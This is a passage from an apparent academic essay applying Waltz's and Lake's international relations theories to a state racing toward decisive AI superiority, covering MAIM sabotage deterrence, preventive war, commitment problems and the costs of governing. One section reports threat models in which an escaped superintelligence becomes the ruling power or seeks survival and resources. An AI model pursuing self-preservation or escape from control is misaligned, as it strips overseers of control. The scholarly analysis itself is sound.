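Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to call the danger impossible, but not a reason to think it likely. Fearon complains that if people may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect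 against it. But he admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons.

Much of the sceptics' case depends on threatened states having time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast other states adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The navy could never have caught them all, but a nuclear power can evidently fall behind for years. An AI could open a similar gap, without the other side noticing, by making better use of existing sensor data. Decisive superiority over China or Russia therefore looks unlikely if they have years to respond, but much more likely if they have only months.

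Whether the leading state would strike first also depends on how much damage it would accept. Winter-Levy notes that one school of American strategists sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A government that thought this way might use a good but imperfect first-strike capability.

These obstacles protect only countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. Brazil and Indonesia have no such protection. One state could therefore dominate most of the world's countries well before it could dominate China, Russia or even North Korea. This would not yet be decisive superiority, but for many governments the effect would be almost the same. Structural realists should expect some of these governments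 to try to get nuclear weapons while they still can.

### The race before superiority is secure

Waltz did not say how soon states must restore a balance of power. If one state neared decisive AI superiority, its rivals would have a deadline, because no alliance or arms programme would help them once it succeeded. Structural realists should therefore expect the leader's main rival to speed up its own AI projects, steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres and perhaps attack it. Hierarchy theorists have no reason to expect milder behaviour from a rival that is under no other state's authority.

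Hendrycks and colleagues start from Waltz's premise that states without a central authority look after their own strength. They conclude that no great power would let another reach a strategic monopoly. If the leader lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and the leader, knowing this, would not try for a monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already exists.

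In their account, rivals would begin with spying and then turn to covert sabotage, for example by getting an insider to corrupt a model's training data. If this failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The leader would struggle to protect its data centres. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

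Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that sabotage could turn into a general war, so they want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of project and attack. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that states don't mistake a commercial chatbot service for a bid for supremacy and attack it.

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, doubt that the threat would work. One of them writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Spies would seldom know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Estimates of the likelihood of a preventive conflict vary. Patell and Guest place another RAND group,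 Zachary Burdette and his colleagues, at the low end and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out such a war. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

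Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, thinks the usual reasons for expecting restraint are weaker for AI. The Americans and Soviets had decades to learn how to live with each other's nuclear weapons, whereas AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months. (He calls such an attack pre-emptive, though it would be a preventive war.)

Optimists about deterrence by sabotage think attacks would usually succeed and stay limited, while the RAND researchers think they would probably fail or escalate. An example with invented numbers shows how these odds affect China's choice. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States gained decisive superiority, and an attack would have a 50 percent chance of preventing this. The attack would also carry a 20 percent risk of a war in which China would lose 100, for an expected loss of 20. If China thinks American superiority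 is 30 percent likely without an attack, attacking would prevent an expected loss of only 15, so China should hold back. If it thinks American superiority is 60 percent likely, attacking would prevent an expected loss of 30, so it should attack.

The loss of 100 is also open to argument. One of IAPS's stated premises is that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall from power or China would no longer be a great power. A Chinese government that expected only to be poorer and less influential would have much less reason to risk a nuclear war.

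The historical evidence gives some support to each side. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, even though China had no bomb until 1964 and so could not have retaliated with one. Spying and deniable sabotage seem much more likely than missile strikes, but they would probably delay an AI project rather than end it.

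Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons nor, at least in public, an effort to get there first. China is building up its chip and AI industries, but that doesn't show whether it is racing to superintelligence. A failure to race would be a serious problem for Waltz's theory if China's leaders believe that superintelligence would be decisive, but it would be little evidence either way if they don't.

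### When no coalition is enough

Once one state's superiority was secure, the others could not outweigh it even together, and it could stop them from growing stronger. The conditions for Waltz's theory would then no longer hold, so if the other states submitted, it would mean that the system he described had ended, not that his theory was wrong.

Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence "could take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy". They cite a 2019 chapter by Maurizio Tinnirello on offensive realism, AI and global hegemony. Mearsheimer's offensive realism is a natural theory to apply because it implies that a great power should take an opportunity for worldwide hegemony. He saw the oceans as the barrier to such hegemony, but they would matter less to a state that could disarm its enemies from a distance.

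The change from anarchy to hierarchy could still be incomplete if, for example, the leading state destroyed every rival AI project but otherwise left other governments alone. Waltz would probably have called this arrangement hierarchy if it lasted, while Lake would call it coercion unless people in the weaker states came to accept the leading state's commands as rightful.

The strongest power might be the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". Proponents of what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control and then die out or lose power permanently. Many of their arguments resemble structural realism. They reason that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to survive and gain resources, much as structural realists reason that almost any goal gives a state a reason to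 want security. Lake's exchange of order for obedience would apply only if the AI needed people to cooperate with it. But Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slower loss of control, in which societies hand over more and more decisions to systems they cannot do without. People might come to accept those decisions as rightful, which would give the AI authority in Lake's sense.

### What the leader would have to offer

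Hierarchy theorists expect weaker states' behaviour to depend on how the leading state treats them. If it protected them, kept trade going and stayed out of matters they wanted to decide themselves, they might come to feel a duty to obey it. If it exploited them, they would obey only out of fear and look for ways around its orders.

Aschenbrenner's plan resembles the bargain that Lake describes. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer not to interfere in the affairs of China and others, and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them, if they accepted limits on building their own. These limits would cover only a few of a state's actions, so the hierarchy would be narrow, although it would extend over most of the world. Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan assumes China would not attack before the United States offered the deal. They also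 worry that the same technology could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

China would also have to believe the American promise. Patell and Guest give two reasons it might not. In the *power shift problem*, the leading state has good reason to keep its word today but would gain far more by breaking it once it is stronger. Suppose the state would gain 20 by breaking its promise but lose 30 in trade and reputation, so it keeps the promise. If AI raises the gain to 500 while the loss stays at 30, it will break the promise. The *type shift problem* is that the leading state's aims may change. A new president might want more than the last one did, or the same officials might come to want domination once it became easy.

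Patell and Guest examine this with a series of simple games. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B waits, A gains decisive superiority and can use it to destroy B's sovereignty, which Patell and Guest call trampling.

A could try to reassure B by spending heavily on something that only a peaceful state would seem to want. This fails because an aggressive A would gain even more from avoiding the war and would spend the same amount, so B learns nothing from the spending. A promise with a penalty for breaking it can work, but in the basic game the penalty must be at least as large as what an aggressive A would gain by dominating B.

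A penalty that large would have to be out of the leader's control. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. They also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, and AI models trained to respect other countries' sovereignty. Congress could demand more say over first strikes. Patell and Guest call the more ambitious of these measures speculative, with good reason, since the leader might build a secret data centre, add ordinary weapons to its arsenal, or become strong enough to take its chips back.

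A state can keep a rival from attacking without earning its complete trust. In the same game, suppose war would lower B's payoff by 40 and being trampled would lower it by 100. B should wait as long as it puts the chance of being trampled below 40 percent. If B sees a 50 percent chance that decisive superiority is possible, a 70 percent chance that A will get it if so, and a 60 percent chance that A would then trample it, the overall chance is only 21 percent. Patell and Guest argue that doubts like these make restraint easier to demonstrate than it first appears. But a rival may hold back only because it thinks war is the worse gamble, without accepting anyone's authority.

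Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare two kinds of promise in *Part III* of a report on hardware that could show how countries use their AI chips. A "balance of power guarantee" stops the leading state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping its computing power or making it share its best models. A "sovereignty guarantee" lets it pull ahead but commits it not to threaten other states' survival. They expect leading states to prefer the sovereignty guarantee. They expect states that are behind to prefer the balance of power guarantee and to press for it early, while they still have something to bargain with.

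The sovereignty guarantee is also much harder to verify. Inspectors might check that a country was not building a known kind of missile shield, but to rule out unforeseen weapons they might eventually have to monitor all its research. Waltz would expect weaker states to insist on a balance of power even when the leader offers a well-verified promise. If many of them settled for the promise instead, that would favour Lake.

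### What governing would cost

Lake's cost model, which uses invented figures for the Cold War, is another way to think about what the leading state would want. Lake did not design the model for AI, so applying it here is an inference, not his prediction.

In the western example, an alliance cost Washington 35 and an empire 45, of which 40 was the cost of governing. Much of that 40 would go on watching and policing foreigners, and AI could make this work far cheaper. A system that reads every message could replace thousands of informers, and drones could replace troops who need barracks. If the cost of governing fell from 40 to 10, the empire would cost 15 in total, less than half as much as the alliance. Empire would be the cheaper choice at any governing cost below 30.

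The main argument against this conclusion is that a state with decisive superiority would lose little if an ally defected. During the Cold War, Washington would have lost 50 from a defection, because it needed allies against the Soviet Union. A state that needs no help might lose only 5. The burden of the alliance would then be 8 and that of the empire 10.5, even with cheap surveillance. The state might not form an alliance either.

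A leader would still have a strong reason to control other states, because any of them might build a superintelligence of its own. It could avoid most of the expense of running an empire by forbidding only such projects, much as Aschenbrenner proposed. The harder these projects were to find, the more intrusive enforcement would have to be. Satellites might be enough if a country needed an enormous data centre. But if a few thousand ordinary chips would do, the leader might have to inspect every university and factory, and the narrow hierarchy would begin to look like an empire.

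The model leaves out rulers who simply want to rule. In the model, the dominant state governs others only when doing so saves it something, but a clique that wanted tribute or flattery might govern them at a loss. Cheap surveillance would make such a clique more dangerous, since it could indulge itself without exhausting the country. Winter-Levy gives a reason to doubt that control would be so easy. The United States had an enormous technological advantage over its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but after many years it had still failed to impose its political aims in either country. But much of that failure came from not knowing who the enemy was or what people would do next, and better AI might reduce these problems.

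### What would count against each view

The predictions depend on a state's position. Some of the evidence for or against them would have to appear before superiority was secure, while states could still choose whether to rely on the leader or prepare to resist it.

| State | Structural realists expect | Hierarchy theorists expect | Against structural realists | Against hierarchy theorists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
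| Main rival | Racing, theft and sabotage while they can still work, then grudging submission | The same at first; willing obedience later only if the leader respects limits | It believes it is about to lose, could prevent this, and does nothing | It evades a restrained leader as much as a harsh one |
| Close allies | More hedging as the lead grows, with their own AI and perhaps nuclear weapons | Continued reliance, with objections to orders outside the old bargain | They give up backups that they could easily afford | They hedge as much as similar countries outside the alliance |
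| Unaligned middle powers | Joint projects, buying from both sides, perhaps a search for nuclear weapons, then submission | Self-reliance, unless the leader's terms are worth some of their sovereignty | They submit while resistance could still work | Credible limits on the leader make no difference to whether they join it |
| Small states | Siding with the likely winner | Accepting protection and obeying even when nobody is watching | They keep obeying orders that the leader no longer enforces or rewards | They stop obeying as soon as enforcement and rewards stop |

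The two views disagree most clearly about close allies, so the behavior of those allies would be the most informative. These states also have enough money and skill to prepare for independence if they want it.

Once one state's superiority was secure, it would be much harder to tell whether others obeyed it from duty or from fear. If the leading state could detect almost every act of disobedience and punish it severely, everybody would obey, whether or not they thought it had a right to command. Hurd's test for coercion is heavy spending on surveillance. That test would fail once AI made surveillance cheap, because low spending would no longer show that people obeyed for reasons other than fear. Researchers also couldn't wait to see whether obedience outlasted the leading state's power, since decisive superiority by definition lasts. They would have to check whether people still obeyed orders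 that the leading state had openly stopped enforcing.

For a middle power, the most important decision would be whether to commit to one side or keep some independence, and it would come early. The games in Patell and Guest have only two players, and a middle power could seldom win a preventive war. The example below, again with invented values, shows how the choice might look to a country deciding whether to align fully with the United States.

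| Outcome | Chance | Value if it aligned | Value if it hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States gains decisive superiority | 60% | 80 | 50 |
| China gains it | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Neither does | 20% | 60 | 70 |
| Expected value | | 62 | 52 |

Alignment looks better here, but only because the country expects the United States to reward its friends if it wins. If Washington would treat them no better than anyone else once it no longer needed them, the 80 falls to 50, the expected value of aligning drops to 44, and hedging becomes the better choice. A structural realist would advise the country to assume 50, because nobody could make Washington keep its promises. A hierarchy theorist would expect an ally with long experience of American protection to assume a higher figure, though American threats over Greenland have given allies a reason to lower it.
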